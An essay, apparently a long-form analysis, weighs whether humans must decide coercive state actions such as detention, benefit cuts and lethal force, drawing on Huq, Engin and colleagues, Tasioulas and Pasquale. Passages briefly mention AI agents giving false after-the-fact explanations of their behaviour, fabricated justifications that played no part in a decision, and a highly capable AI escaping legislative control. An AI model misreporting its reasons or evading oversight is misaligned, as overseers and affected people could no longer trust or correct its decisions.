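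*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) sorts decisions by how much individual discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is, rather than by the size of the loss. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm may do most or all of the deciding. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only humans should decide. In all other cases, humans should do most or all of the deciding, and algorithms should take part only as far as rigorous research shows that they help.

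This produces quite different results from Huq's list. Applying a rule that ends a benefit when weekly earnings pass a fixed sum takes no discretion, so a trustworthy program could stop the payments by itself, even if the recipient had nothing else to live on. Choosing an artist to decorate a railway station takes a great deal of discretion, so a human should do it, although nobody would go hungry if the choice were poor. Discretion is a good guide to whether software can apply a standard at all, but a worse guide to how much protection someone needs from a mistake. Even the earnings rule gives the right result only if the earnings figure is correct, and the recipients in *Goldberg* challenged decisions that they said rested on wrong facts or misapplied rules.

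The choice of feature therefore changes who is entitled to protection. If a human decision matters because the state is using force, detention and forced medication are the central cases, and a welfare recipient has a weaker claim than someone on a no-fly list. If it matters because the person will suffer irreparable harm while waiting for a correction, the destitute recipient has a stronger claim than most travellers, and the woman who has lost half her care hours has as good a claim as either.

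## The argument that someone must answer for coercion

Police can lock a man in a cell and a benefits agency can stop the money he lives on, whether or not he agrees. Engin and Hand hold that a state may do such things only if somebody answers for them. Their paper *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025) argues that humans must keep certain functions of government because democratic legitimacy requires it, however capable machines become. Engin and colleagues developed the argument in July 2026. Applied to coercion, it runs like this:

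1. Coercion is legitimate only if some agent answers for it.
2. To answer for a decision, an agent must bear responsibility for it and be open to sanction, removal or being overruled.
3. Software cannot bear responsibility, and nobody can sanction it in any sense that matters.
4. So the chain of authorisation behind a coercive decision must end in a human who takes part in making it.

A chain of authorisation connects a decision to the people in whose name the state acts. In parliamentary government, this chain traditionally ran from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate, and a critic could name each link. Engin and colleagues accept that auditors can log a program's outputs and inspect its logic, but they think accountability also requires someone who is responsible for the result.

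They also require a person to take part in the decision before it takes effect. Supervising from a distance or reviewing outputs afterward is not enough. The judge who reads the file on Monday satisfies Huq's test but not this one, because the detention has already taken effect.

This argument does not depend on machines deciding badly. In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom, but that kind of argument weakens if machines improve. Engin and colleagues leave open whether humans judge better. They would still want an officer to decide even if the station's software predicted missed court dates perfectly. A state that followed their advice might therefore knowingly accept more mistaken detentions than necessary.

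### Three objections and the replies

One objection is that officials have already decided when they write the rules and choose the risk factors and the threshold, so the software merely carries out their decision when it sends a man to a cell. Engin and colleagues reply that nobody can fully specify the decisions in the core beforehand. Suppose the man looks after his mother, who cannot manage alone overnight. The officials never considered such a case, so it is hard to say that they decided it.

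The reply works for him, but it does not cover everything Engin and colleagues put in the core. Their criteria also include coercive power and irreversible consequences, and a state can coerce people under a rule that leaves nothing to judgment. If a statute ends a benefit once weekly earnings pass a fixed sum, the legislators foresaw exactly what would happen to a recipient who earned more. Engin and colleagues would have to drop such decisions from the core or find another reason for involving a human in them.

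The reply is stronger against learned models, because nobody chose their weights. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that AI agents might commit, traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias thought it hard to hold them responsible for machine behaviour they could not control. Society would then have to ban the machine or accept that nobody was responsible for what it did.

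A risk score at a police station is easier to control than an AI agent because officials can test a fixed model before they use it. If they learn that it will wrongly flag one in twenty people who would have come to court, and they use it anyway, they have chosen that error rate, though not which people will be wrongly flagged.

Another objection is that a second AI system could check the first. For example, the police might install a program that re-examines every high score and blocks any detention that the record does not support. Engin and colleagues answer that the second program adds complexity, but no human understands more or takes more responsibility as a result.

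This reply succeeds because combining two things that cannot bear responsibility does not produce one that can. But it rules out the checker only as a substitute for a person. If the program sent doubtful cases to a human officer to decide, the man might be glad of the extra check.

A third objection, which Engin and colleagues regard as the most powerful, is that well-designed software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. Two custody officers may treat identical suspects differently, and neither may be able to say why. An inspector can rerun a program with one fact changed and see whether the result changes, but she cannot do this with an officer's past decision. Engin and colleagues concede all this, but reply that these gains improve what the system does and leave open who answers for it.

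That distinction is right, but it does not fully answer one argument for automation. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* suggests that machine learning, used responsibly, might serve democratic accountability better than government does now, because algorithms might carry out the decisions of democratic institutions more faithfully. Suppose a legislature allows detention only for people likely to miss court. Officers might detain men who were rude to them and record a different reason. If software scored the risk instead, a parliamentary committee could check whether rudeness affected the score and question the minister if it did. A good record cannot replace a person who answers for the decision, but it is very difficult to make anyone answer without one.

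### Humans whom nobody can sanction

Many of the people who now make coercive decisions are hard to sanction. In the United States, judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, and police officers often have qualified immunity, which protects them from such claims unless they violated clearly established law. A judge who wrongly keeps the man in custody on Monday will probably pay nothing and keep her job.

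Engin and colleagues could reply that sanction is only one item on their list, which also includes removing or overruling the agent. A higher court can overrule a judge, but a court can also overrule software's output, and an agency can remove software by switching it off. Software therefore seems to qualify unless personal punishment is necessary, and that requirement would exclude many judges.

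Jurors are an even harder case for this argument. They can convict a defendant without giving reasons, and nobody punishes them for an honest mistake, yet few people think this makes a jury's verdict illegitimate.

The best way to save the premise is to interpret answering for coercion as bearing responsibility for it. A judge or juror can understand that she has wronged someone, and others can reasonably blame her even if no court will hold her liable. Software cannot understand that it has wronged anyone, and blaming it achieves nothing. This difference is real, but under this interpretation the detained man would get much less than the premise first seemed to offer. He would have someone to blame, and perhaps an apology, whereas the possibility of sanction or removal would have given him some control over the people who hold power over him.

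Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, argue for excluding machines on a different ground, that an algorithm's decision cannot be a public decision, meaning one made in the name of the public. This would explain the use of juries better than an account based on sanctions does, because twelve citizens can act for the community even if nobody can discipline them. But an official who applies an exact earnings limit adds nothing of her own, and it is not obvious why her decision is made in the name of the public if a program's identical decision is not.

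### Answering for a system

A minister could answer for a system of detention without deciding who is detained. Engin and colleagues describe roughly this arrangement in government before algorithms, when a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under their authority and could lose office over it. No minister read every welfare claim, and if ministers could answer for thousands of decisions made by clerks, it is not clear why they could not answer for thousands made by software.

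Engin and colleagues first define accountability as requiring a human agent or an institution, but the core of their argument requires a human who is present in the act of deciding. Their premises about responsibility and sanction support only the first requirement. These premises show that somebody must answer for every deprivation, but not that somebody must decide each one.

Engin and colleagues might answer that the clerks could tell a manager or refuse to apply a rule when they saw it produce an absurd result, and that the minister could discipline them if they behaved badly. Software will not report such a result unless somebody has designed it to. This is a good reason to keep people who understand the work and have permission to stop it. Ten such people who sampled cases and investigated complaints might notice more problems than a hundred who approved every file.

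They also worry, more practically, that when software takes a series of steps towards a welfare or immigration decision, the designer, buyer, operator and overseer can each blame another. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. A government could reduce this problem by naming the responsible person before it switches the system on.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) supports holding institutions responsible. It treats agencies and private firms as agents of the public when they design or run systems that affect people's rights, because they make the choices that determine the results. They set the criteria and manage the errors, while the public usually sees only the outputs and cannot tell whether the work was careful. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further. It would place responsibility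 entirely on the people who configure a system and make firms strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. A firm could not escape liability by showing that no one predicted what its software did. Investigators would rely on records made while the system was running, because an AI agent's later explanation of its behaviour may be false.

Strict liability deals with much of Matthias's responsibility gap, because a defendant can be liable for an error they did not foresee. It works less well against the state. Taxpayers fund the damages, so the officials who chose a bad system may hardly notice, and damages cannot restore the time a person lost in detention. A named minister who could lose office would have a stronger reason to care about failures, but probably only those large enough to cause a scandal, which one man's wrongful weekend in a cell is unlikely to do.

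When power is split between levels of government, it is harder to decide which minister should answer for an AI system. Engin and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Health Service. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for AI systems used in them. A Scottish health minister could therefore have to answer for software that she had limited power to regulate. Engin and colleagues conclude that the level of government with the democratic mandate for the service should answer for the system, whichever level built it. That is sensible, but the minister would also need the power to refuse the system.

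None of these difficulties shows that a human must approve each case. A minister who answers for a detention system has the same trouble with human staff, whose mistakes can also be hard to trace and too small to cause a scandal. The argument for involving a person in each decision must rest on other grounds, such as what the detained man is owed while he waits or the kind of judgment his circumstances require.

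### The human who absorbs the blame

Putting a person in each decision can also help an institution avoid answering for it. Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, protecting the system and its builders as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds this pattern in accounts of a crash involving an Uber autonomous vehicle, the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Chernobyl disaster. It quotes Elish on an autopilot that had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, which left the human pilot as the only part that could have failed. The paper warns that "human-in-the-loop" can protect AI companies in the same way, by shifting liability to users and contractors while the provider disclaims the harm.

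*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that services loans and proposes freezing customers' accounts. A human reviews three hundred proposals a day and approves the freezes, which leaves 96 seconds for each proposal in an eight-hour day without breaks. She meets the literal requirements of the argument for a non-delegable core, because she is human, she is present before each freeze takes effect, and her employer can dismiss her.

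The book treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight has failed. The mistake came earlier, when the system inferred something about the customer and planned a freeze from that inference, and she had neither the information nor the authority to prevent it. The book adds that under European and Indian data protection law the organisation remains accountable, and her approval does not shift that accountability to her.

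Engin and colleagues would not accept this reviewer either, since they reject oversight by people who lack the capacity or authority to contest an output. Their conclusion should therefore state that the human who takes part must be able to understand the case and refuse. Otherwise a police force could meet the requirement by putting an exhausted sergeant in front of a screen and disciplining him when something went wrong, while the managers who gave him 96 seconds would not have to answer for anything.

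Even an officer with enough time may protect himself from sanction by detaining everyone with a high score. If he releases a man with a high score and the man disappears, his superiors will find the score in the file and ask why he ignored it. If he detains a man who would have come to court, nobody will know. Harsher penalties for mistakes give him more reason to follow the score. A rule that made him answer for releases but never for detentions would make a human accountable, but it would also cause many people to be detained unnecessarily.

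### Why better systems are harder to question

Engin and Hand call the central difficulty the accountability-capability paradox. As a system improves, institutions face more pressure to rely on it, and humans have less basis for second-guessing it. Engin and colleagues argue that deferring to the system in these decisions amounts to delegating them.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an officer and a program each predict whether a man will come to court. The officer is right 70 per cent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the program is right with probability *p* and the officer with probability *q*, then when they disagree the chance that the program is right is

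*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

| Program's accuracy | Chance the program is right when they disagree | Cases per 1,000 where the program is wrong and the officer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 210 |
| 90% | 79% | 70 |
| 99% | 98% | 7 |

With the best program, the officer would disagree in 304 cases out of every 1,000 and be wrong in 297 of them. If he knows this, he ought to defer unless he has evidence that the program lacked, such as a hospital letter showing why the man missed his last hearing. An officer who defers without such evidence is being reasonable rather than showing automation bias, but he contributes nothing to the decision. Training him to be more sceptical would make the results worse.

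*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a more extreme version. Democracies already delegate power to unelected central banks and constitutional courts, and this works because legislatures can monitor these bodies and take the power back. If an AI system understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood it, that control could fail. A program that predicts court appearances is far less capable than that, and officials can test it without matching its skill by counting how many of the people it cleared came to court. But they cannot know how many of the people it detained would have come, so its record is hardest to check in the cases where it takes away someone's liberty.

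Engin and colleagues say that only institutional design can deal with the paradox, and Engin and Hand suggest AI audit courts and algorithmic juries. These bodies could help make an agency answer for its software. But the core requires a human to take part in the decision itself, and these bodies would not provide that unless they considered every case.

*To boldly go where AI must not go alone*, a paper on expert work, has a more promising idea for individual cases. It argues that people who look for errors after the fact stop paying attention when a system is very reliable. It proposes instead to reserve certain stages of a procedure for human authority, where people have written the standards that define good work. At the police station, the program could predict whether the man will come to court, and the officer could decide whether that risk justifies a weekend in a cell for a minor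 theft, given that his mother is alone at home. The officer would still have to make that decision even if the program's predictions became more accurate.

This division of work addresses the paradox better than asking the officer to repeat the machine's prediction. It also shows that humans have most to contribute to decisions that need judgment about a particular person's life. The fixed earnings limit may involve no such decision to reserve for a human. A human might check that the earnings figure is right, but a second source of data might do that as well or better.

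### A rule modelled on outsourcing

American law bars federal agencies from outsourcing inherently governmental functions, which are those "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. Rookard proposes that Congress and the executive branch create a matching category of inherently human functions, which agencies could not hand over to algorithms.

Rookard finds that Congress and the executive developed the outsourcing rule because they worried about what outsourcing would do to the government's independence, accountability and capacity. Some scholars have suggested instead that the rule grew out of constitutional limits on delegating power to private parties. Rookard thinks algorithms raise similar worries to outsourcing. His proposal is therefore a policy that a legislature can adopt without proving that a machine could never hold legitimate authority.

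The argument about accountability can leave out whether officials are still able to make these decisions themselves. An agency that contracts out its work may lose the staff who know how to do it, and the same could happen if it hands the work to software. An officer who has not assessed a suspect by himself for five years is poorly placed to overrule an algorithm's score. Requiring humans to keep making some decisions would preserve the skill they need to question the decisions that algorithms make.

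The comparison with outsourcing is imperfect. A contractor's employee is a human whom someone can dismiss, so the outsourcing rule must do more than ensure that an accountable person is present. It also keeps public work under public control. That concern applies easily to a risk score that a police force buys from a company and cannot inspect, but less easily to a points system that the force wrote itself and could explain on one page.

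Rookard acknowledges that the outsourcing rule has confused agencies for decades, so he defines his own category by lasting harm and wants the groups most affected to help fill in the details. Disabled people who receive home care could then help decide whether software may set their hours. Consultation would give officials information they often lack, but it would not necessarily produce a clear boundary. People waiting for asylum might welcome software that approved strong claims in a day but object to the same software refusing anyone. Accommodating both views would require treating approvals and refusals separately, for example by reserving only refusals for humans, rather than applying a single label to the whole function.

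The proposal is more specific than the non-delegable core about what happens when an agency breaks the rule. Ombuds offices and inspectors general would enforce it from within government, and anyone directly harmed by inappropriate automation could sue. Engin and colleagues offer a test of legitimacy, which is of little use to someone held in a cell. A right to sue would at least let that person take the agency to court afterwards.

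The court would then have to decide whether a human had performed the function or only signed off on it, which requires the same evidence as detecting nominal review. The claim should be against the agency, because it chose the software and set the workload. Otherwise, the official who signed could be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

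## The argument from dignity and the right to be heard

A man held in a police cell because of a software decision may know which minister is accountable for the software and still object that nobody listened to him, even if the decision was correct. People who make this objection often say that automation offends human dignity, but that phrase covers at least four claims, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

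| Claim | What the state owes him | Why a machine supposedly cannot provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | A chance to answer the case before someone who understands him and can change the result | It processes his words without understanding them |
| Reciprocity | A judge who could be judged in the same way | It cannot go to prison or go hungry |
| Individual justice | A decision based on his own circumstances | It infers what he will do from what other people did |
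| Mercy and empathy | Someone who can feel for him and relent | It has no feelings |

In each row, the conclusion that a human must decide follows only if both premises are true.

### Being heard

In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that due process, the fair procedure a state owes people before it acts against them, has four core elements: a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment, and a chance to appeal. He would allow exceptions only for the most trivial or routine cases. He cites *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a school must tell pupils what it accuses them of and hear their side, even for a suspension of ten days or less. Someone facing a weekend in jail has at least as strong a claim to a hearing.

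*Goss* doesn't settle who must do the hearing. Pasquale knows of no highest court that has decided whether it must be a human, and he infers that it must because all the cases involved humans confronting humans. This is weak evidence, since those courts didn't have to consider machines. He also cites *Morgan v. United States*, an older case about administrative hearings, for the principle that whoever hears a case must decide it. A sergeant who only types the man's statement into a form doesn't meet that standard, because he hears the man but doesn't decide the case.

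Huq argues that people may want to be heard because they value taking part for its own sake, or because they want to say something that could change the result. He thinks neither interest supports a right to a human decision.

Huq argues against valuing participation for its own sake. He points out that most criminal defendants use their right to counsel to have a lawyer speak for them, so the law seems to protect their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He adds that human hearings can be humiliating. An official may rank someone in minutes, discuss her failings in public and dislike her for bad reasons. A woman who must describe an addiction to get her payments restored might well prefer to tell a machine. But the example of counsel does not show that people can do without a human listener, because a defendant who lets a lawyer speak for him still has one. Huq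 also concedes that he has no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who ties the law's moral claim on citizens to their taking part as equals.

The interest in changing the result is easier to see in the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq gives three reasons for not basing a right on her case. Many legal rules allow only a fixed set of facts to count, so nothing else an applicant says can matter. If the data are faulty, the agency should correct them for everybody. And an appeal will attract undeserving applicants, some of whom a reviewer will believe. Wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than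 the strength of the case.

These replies work better against appeals than against hearings. An agency can still apply a fixed rule to a false fact, and Taylor was not asking for an exception to any rule. The agency should correct its database, but it may not know of an error until someone like Taylor complains. If articulate and well-off people are more likely to appeal, the agency can hear everyone before it stops their payments, as the Supreme Court required for welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

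Even so, this does not show that the listener must be human. Huq points out that a machine could have evidence about the individual while a human relied on statistics. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can now read a letter explaining that the court posted its notices to an address the man had left. If such a program released him because of the letter, he would have received most of what he wanted from a hearing. Some research finds that people who have a hearing before an official are more likely to obey the law later, though other researchers have challenged this finding. If the effect is real, it gives the state a reason to provide human hearings, but it does not show that the man has a right to one.

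### Reasons that make no difference

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas argues that an accurate explanation is not enough. He begins with Plato's comparison of two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor treats slaves by trial and error and expects them to obey. The doctor who treats free citizens explains the illness, learns from the patient and prescribes nothing without consent. Tasioulas thinks a judge should resemble the second doctor, because law ought to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. Being able to plan around a published law does a person little good unless officials decide his case by that law and can show him that they did.

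Even the designers of a learned model may not understand why it reached a decision, or the only explanation may be too technical for the person affected. A clear explanation may also fail to justify the decision. Tasioulas describes a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. A system called Lex Machina predicts the results of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Even if its predictions are accurate, a law firm's past losses don't justify ruling against its client.

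A machine could produce a respectable legal justification that had no influence on its decision. Tasioulas compares such justifications to fool's gold. The law professor Eugene Volokh would accept them. He argues that "what matters is the result, not the process", and proposes that AI could replace judges if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did.

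Huq replies that human minds are opaque too. Scientists have no generally accepted theory of how thinking arises in the brain, and people deal with one another by attributing beliefs and asking questions afterwards. States also do many things without giving reasons, from stopping people in the street to refusing to hear an appeal. He says that a machine's designers supplied the reasons earlier, when they chose the data and the goal, and that other software can now help explain the results. He cites a tool by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, whose paper is also the source of Tasioulas's example of the wolves and huskies. Showing that the classifier relied on snow explains the classification but gives no reason to accept it.

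Huq is right that the comparison should be with real judges, some of whom decide on a hunch and find reasons afterwards. Tasioulas accepts that judges fall short, but replies that with a human judge we can at least hope for something better. That hope does little to help someone whose judge has already made up her mind. He also accepts that older, rule-based programs might overcome the problem of explanation. If a points system detains a man for missing two hearings and having no fixed address, those facts both produced the decision and explain it. The demand for genuine reasons therefore counts against some machine-learning models and some judges, but not against simple programs.

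### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom Pasquale quotes at length, argue that judgment in a liberal democracy must have "role-reversibility", meaning that those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. The judge can then see the decision as applying limits that citizens have placed on themselves, though this time to someone else, and the person before her can see the process as one that citizens carry out themselves, though someone else is doing it today. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is valuable even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Pasquale adds that people should be able to plead with someone who can feel what prison or the loss of benefits would be like.

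It is hard to say how reversible the roles of judge and judged must be. A citizen who orders an asylum seeker's detention will never be in immigration detention in her own country, and a wealthy judge is unlikely to depend on welfare. If the judge must face a real prospect of the same treatment, many human decisions fail the test. If she only has to be able to be hurt by imprisonment, every human passes, but this includes an official imposed by a foreign army, so the test is no longer connected to democratic self-government.

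Software can also meet part of the requirement. Legislators who approve a risk score may later be arrested and scored by it, so they have accepted a limit on themselves. But software cannot supply a fellow citizen to carry out the process. Tasioulas explains that this might matter because, in a trial, the same law guides the judge and the parties, and by answering their arguments the judge treats them as people who can reason as she does. She is also accountable to a particular person for a particular decision, whereas a program's designers are accountable more diffusely to everyone it affects.

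Some people subject to these decisions agree with him. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that the human might make more mistakes, although she would choose the algorithm herself. Huq suspects that such preferences may fade and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. Even if that happens, many ways of showing respect depend on custom, and a state that ignores today's customs can insult the people who live by them.

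### Individual justice

In a 2018 study by the computer scientist Reuben Binns and colleagues, which Huq cites, some participants thought it inherently unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. Binns later defended human judgment by appealing to individual justice, the ideal of assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. An algorithm that learns from earlier cases cannot meet this ideal by itself, however accurate it becomes.

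Eric Loomis made a similar objection in Wisconsin, where a court had used a risk score in sentencing him. He complained that the score was based on other offenders' records. The state's Supreme Court answered that the score gave the judge "more complete information". Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, are less sure that scores make the picture more complete, because data about a person's life leaves out whatever is hard to measure. A database tends to record what people did but not why. It may show the same two missed hearings for a man who overslept and for one whose notices went to the wrong flat.

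Human decision-makers generalise too. A magistrate who thinks a man with no address may abscond is drawing on other people she has seen. Huq asks why statistics about whole populations can justify making everyone wear a seat belt but cannot justify a prediction about bail. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a seat-belt law imposes the same small burden on everyone, while detention imposes a heavy one on a few. But if it is wrong to detain a man because people like him have missed court, it is also wrong when a magistrate does it from experience, and the objection would then be to predictive detention itself.

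The magistrate can add attention to a fact that nobody thought to put in the record. This attention is valuable but unevenly distributed. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum judges who were assigned cases at random, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Those applicants had individual attention, and for many of them the choice of judge may have mattered more than anything else in their lives. Tasioulas replies that discretion need not cause such variation if judges respond reliably to good reasons, but the figures cast doubt on whether they do.

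Statistical evidence is more troubling when the state uses it to establish what someone has already done. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90 percent of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's depends on what the screen is showing. The owner would still have believed it was blue if it had been red.

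Suppose nine in ten welfare recipients with a certain pattern of bank deposits have been working without declaring it, and an agency stops a woman's payments because her deposits fit the pattern. The evidence against her would have been the same if she had never worked. Huq thinks the main drawback of using such evidence is that it weakens deterrence, since people have less reason to obey a rule if obeying it doesn't protect them. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions anyway.

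The woman still has a complaint of her own, because the agency has accused her of something and taken the money she lives on, using evidence that had nothing to do with whether she did it. She is entitled to better evidence, such as an employer's record. But a program could check that record as well as a clerk could, so her right to be treated as an individual does not by itself give her a right to a human decision.

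### Mercy and empathy

Someone who accepts that the rule applies to him may still ask the state for mercy. Huq considers this a poor basis for a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. He also notes that mercy has become rare in criminal justice, where one would most expect it.

His reply confuses receiving mercy with being considered for it. An applicant for a discretionary grant has no right to the money, but she can fairly complain if the agency throws her form away unread. Similarly, a prisoner might have a right to plead with someone able to grant mercy, even though that person may refuse.

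Whether the decision-maker must be human depends partly on what mercy is. Tasioulas observes that lawmakers can write mercy into the rules, for example in sentencing guidelines that treat repentance as a ground for leniency. Software could apply a discount for everyone who pleads guilty early and apologises. Judging whether the apology is sincere is harder, though judges are often fooled too. But software cannot be moved by someone's plight, and if mercy means relenting out of compassion, a machine that lacks feeling cannot show it. Solove and Matsumi argue more broadly that decisions about people's lives need emotion and moral judgment, which algorithms may never be able to supply.

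Compassion can also favour the people whom officials find easy to like. Huq warns that giving street-level officials more room for empathy also gives them more room for prejudice, and makes the results harder to correct. He prefers compassion that works through institutions, such as Britain's National Health Service. This is a reasonable view of how to pay for medicine, but it helps less with a prisoner who wants two days' release for a funeral, because the rules may not account for how much that funeral matters to him.

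Cary Coglianese, an administrative law scholar generally optimistic about automation, tries to separate empathy from the decision. He fears that automated agencies will lack human care, however accurate they become. But he points out that human decisions are often unfeeling too, and that a right to them would preserve human errors for the sake of empathy. He proposes that courts instead develop a right to human empathy. A machine could decide whether a disabled man qualifies for benefits, while staff freed from paperwork by the machine listened to him and helped him with his claim.

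This would be a real improvement where the helper can find a missing document and send it back to the machine. It is much less satisfactory once the decision has gone against him. A kind official who cannot change anything may leave him feeling managed, and *Morgan*'s principle that the person who hears must decide partly guards against this. Coglianese's proposal would be stronger if the helper could suspend a decision while someone reviewed it.

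### Two detainees

Suppose police arrest two men with identical records on the same day for the same offence. Each writes a statement. The first man's goes to a duty judge and the second man's goes to a program. The judge and the program both correctly order detention, and the men receive the same written reasons. It isn't obvious that the state has wronged the second man.

If a learned model scored the second man and a different program wrote the reasons on his page afterwards, the page misinforms him about why he is in a cell. He might spend the weekend collecting evidence against grounds that played no part in the decision. That would wrong him, but a judge would wrong the first man in the same way if the man's accent had really influenced the decision. Asking the second man to write a statement was also a pretence if nothing he wrote could have changed the result, and a judge could do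 the same to the first man.

Now suppose the program is a points system that acted on exactly the reasons it printed and would have released him if his statement had shown that his record was wrong. He has been heard in the way Catherine Taylor needed. But unlike in the first man's case, nobody who understands what a weekend in a cell is like considered letting him off, and no fellow citizen looked at his case and decided that locking him up was right.

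These losses are real but modest when the decision is correct and the reasons are genuine. Part of the insult also comes from seeing other people get a human judge. In Plato's example, slaves got one kind of doctor and free citizens another. Similarly, a state that reserved its judges for people who could pay would wrong everyone it sent to the program. If the program judged ministers as well as burglars, the second man could not complain of unequal treatment.

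Tasioulas does not claim that the value of a human judge always outweighs better results, and would decide separately for each use of algorithms. People disagree about whether it is more dignified to be judged by a human or by an algorithm, so the state might let them choose.

Pasquale gives a reason to be careful with such choices. He imagines a state offering disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program read their social media and end their benefits without appeal if it finds them fit for work. Some would sign because they needed the money. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce such bargains even if the people who accept them would be better off on some utilitarian calculation. The man in the cell faces similar pressure if he must choose between a machine tonight and a judge on Monday. The choice would be fair only if the judge were available about as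 soon as the machine.

### Decisions to kill

Killing is the most extreme interference with a person's body, and the dignity argument is most familiar from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, set it out in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. He argued that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each death. In his view, a machine cannot do this because it has no morality and cannot die, and using one removes the chance for a person to decide not to shoot. He called for national moratoria on such weapons, and states have since discussed a treaty.

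Critics reply that being killed by a soldier is no more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon. A gunner shelling a distant trench doesn't deliberate about each person in it, and a soldier who sees his target may fire out of panic or hatred.

A German case supports part of this reply. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. As Huq recounts, the Court relied on human dignity and objected to treating people as objects while stripping them of their rights. The defence minister would have given the order, so a human decision was not enough to respect the passengers' dignity.

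Heyns's defenders can answer that his argument concerns how someone decides to kill, and that a soldier who fires without thinking could have thought. This reply resembles Tasioulas's hope for better judges, but it has more force here because someone who has been killed cannot appeal. But the reply covers less of war than it first appears to, because Heyns was concerned with cases where deliberation is feasible, and someone firing at map coordinates may have little more to deliberate about than a machine would.

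Huq makes an argument that doesn't mention dignity. Automation reduces the resources needed for each use of a power, so fully automated drones might lead a state to kill more often. If keeping a human involved reduced the killing without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks one could plausibly call it an obligation. This argument depends on facts about how armies behave, which makes it easier to test than a claim about the dignity of dying.

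Most of the claims about hearings do not apply on a battlefield. Nobody gives an enemy soldier a chance to explain himself or appeal before shooting him, whether a human or a machine fires. Role-reversibility applies to soldiers facing each other across a trench, but hardly to a drone pilot thousands of miles from the target. A human can still recognise that a particular man is surrendering or helpless, and can hold fire out of pity when the law would allow a shot.

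Heyns's argument therefore applies only partly to detention. The detained man is alive and can still speak, so someone can correct a mistake by releasing him, though they cannot give back the time he lost. This weakens the case for human deliberation before every detention and makes the claim to a hearing, which was useless in combat, the main argument. A prompt hearing before someone with the power to release him could therefore meet much of the objection.

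Physical restraint is closer to lethal force because the danger can change within seconds. A nurse holding down a patient may notice that the patient has stopped struggling or cannot breathe. Even if software could safely decide when to begin restraint, someone in the room would need the authority to end it.

Forced treatment raises a different difficulty, because overriding a patient's refusal is an ethical decision. She may refuse a drug because it dulls her mind, and may prefer to keep hearing voices if she can also keep painting. Doctors can predict the drug's effects, perhaps with a machine's help. But Huq says that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical element, so on his own account a human should decide whether to override her. If she asked for the drug, software could approve the prescription without depriving her of anything.

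## Error, irreversible harm and the claim that machines decide better

The arguments from accountability and dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. A more practical argument for human involvement is that machines make mistakes, and some cannot be undone. If a judge finds a mistake on Monday, the man wrongly held in a cell has already lost his weekend, so a check before such a decision takes effect is worth more than an equally careful check afterwards. Checking beforehand matters less when the loss is small and reversible. If a library's software wrongly fines a reader, a librarian can refund the money the next week, and it would be unreasonable to make someone approve every fine.

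Automation also multiplies mistakes. A program that misreads adjourned hearings as missed ones harms people at every station until somebody notices, not just those on one sergeant's shift. In 2013, Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to handle unemployment claims. By 2015 its predictive tool had marked 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of those, or roughly 34,000, were false accusations, according to Huq's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* in Psyche. Michigan punished unemployment fraud with large fines, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million, so it had little financial reason to look for a fault.

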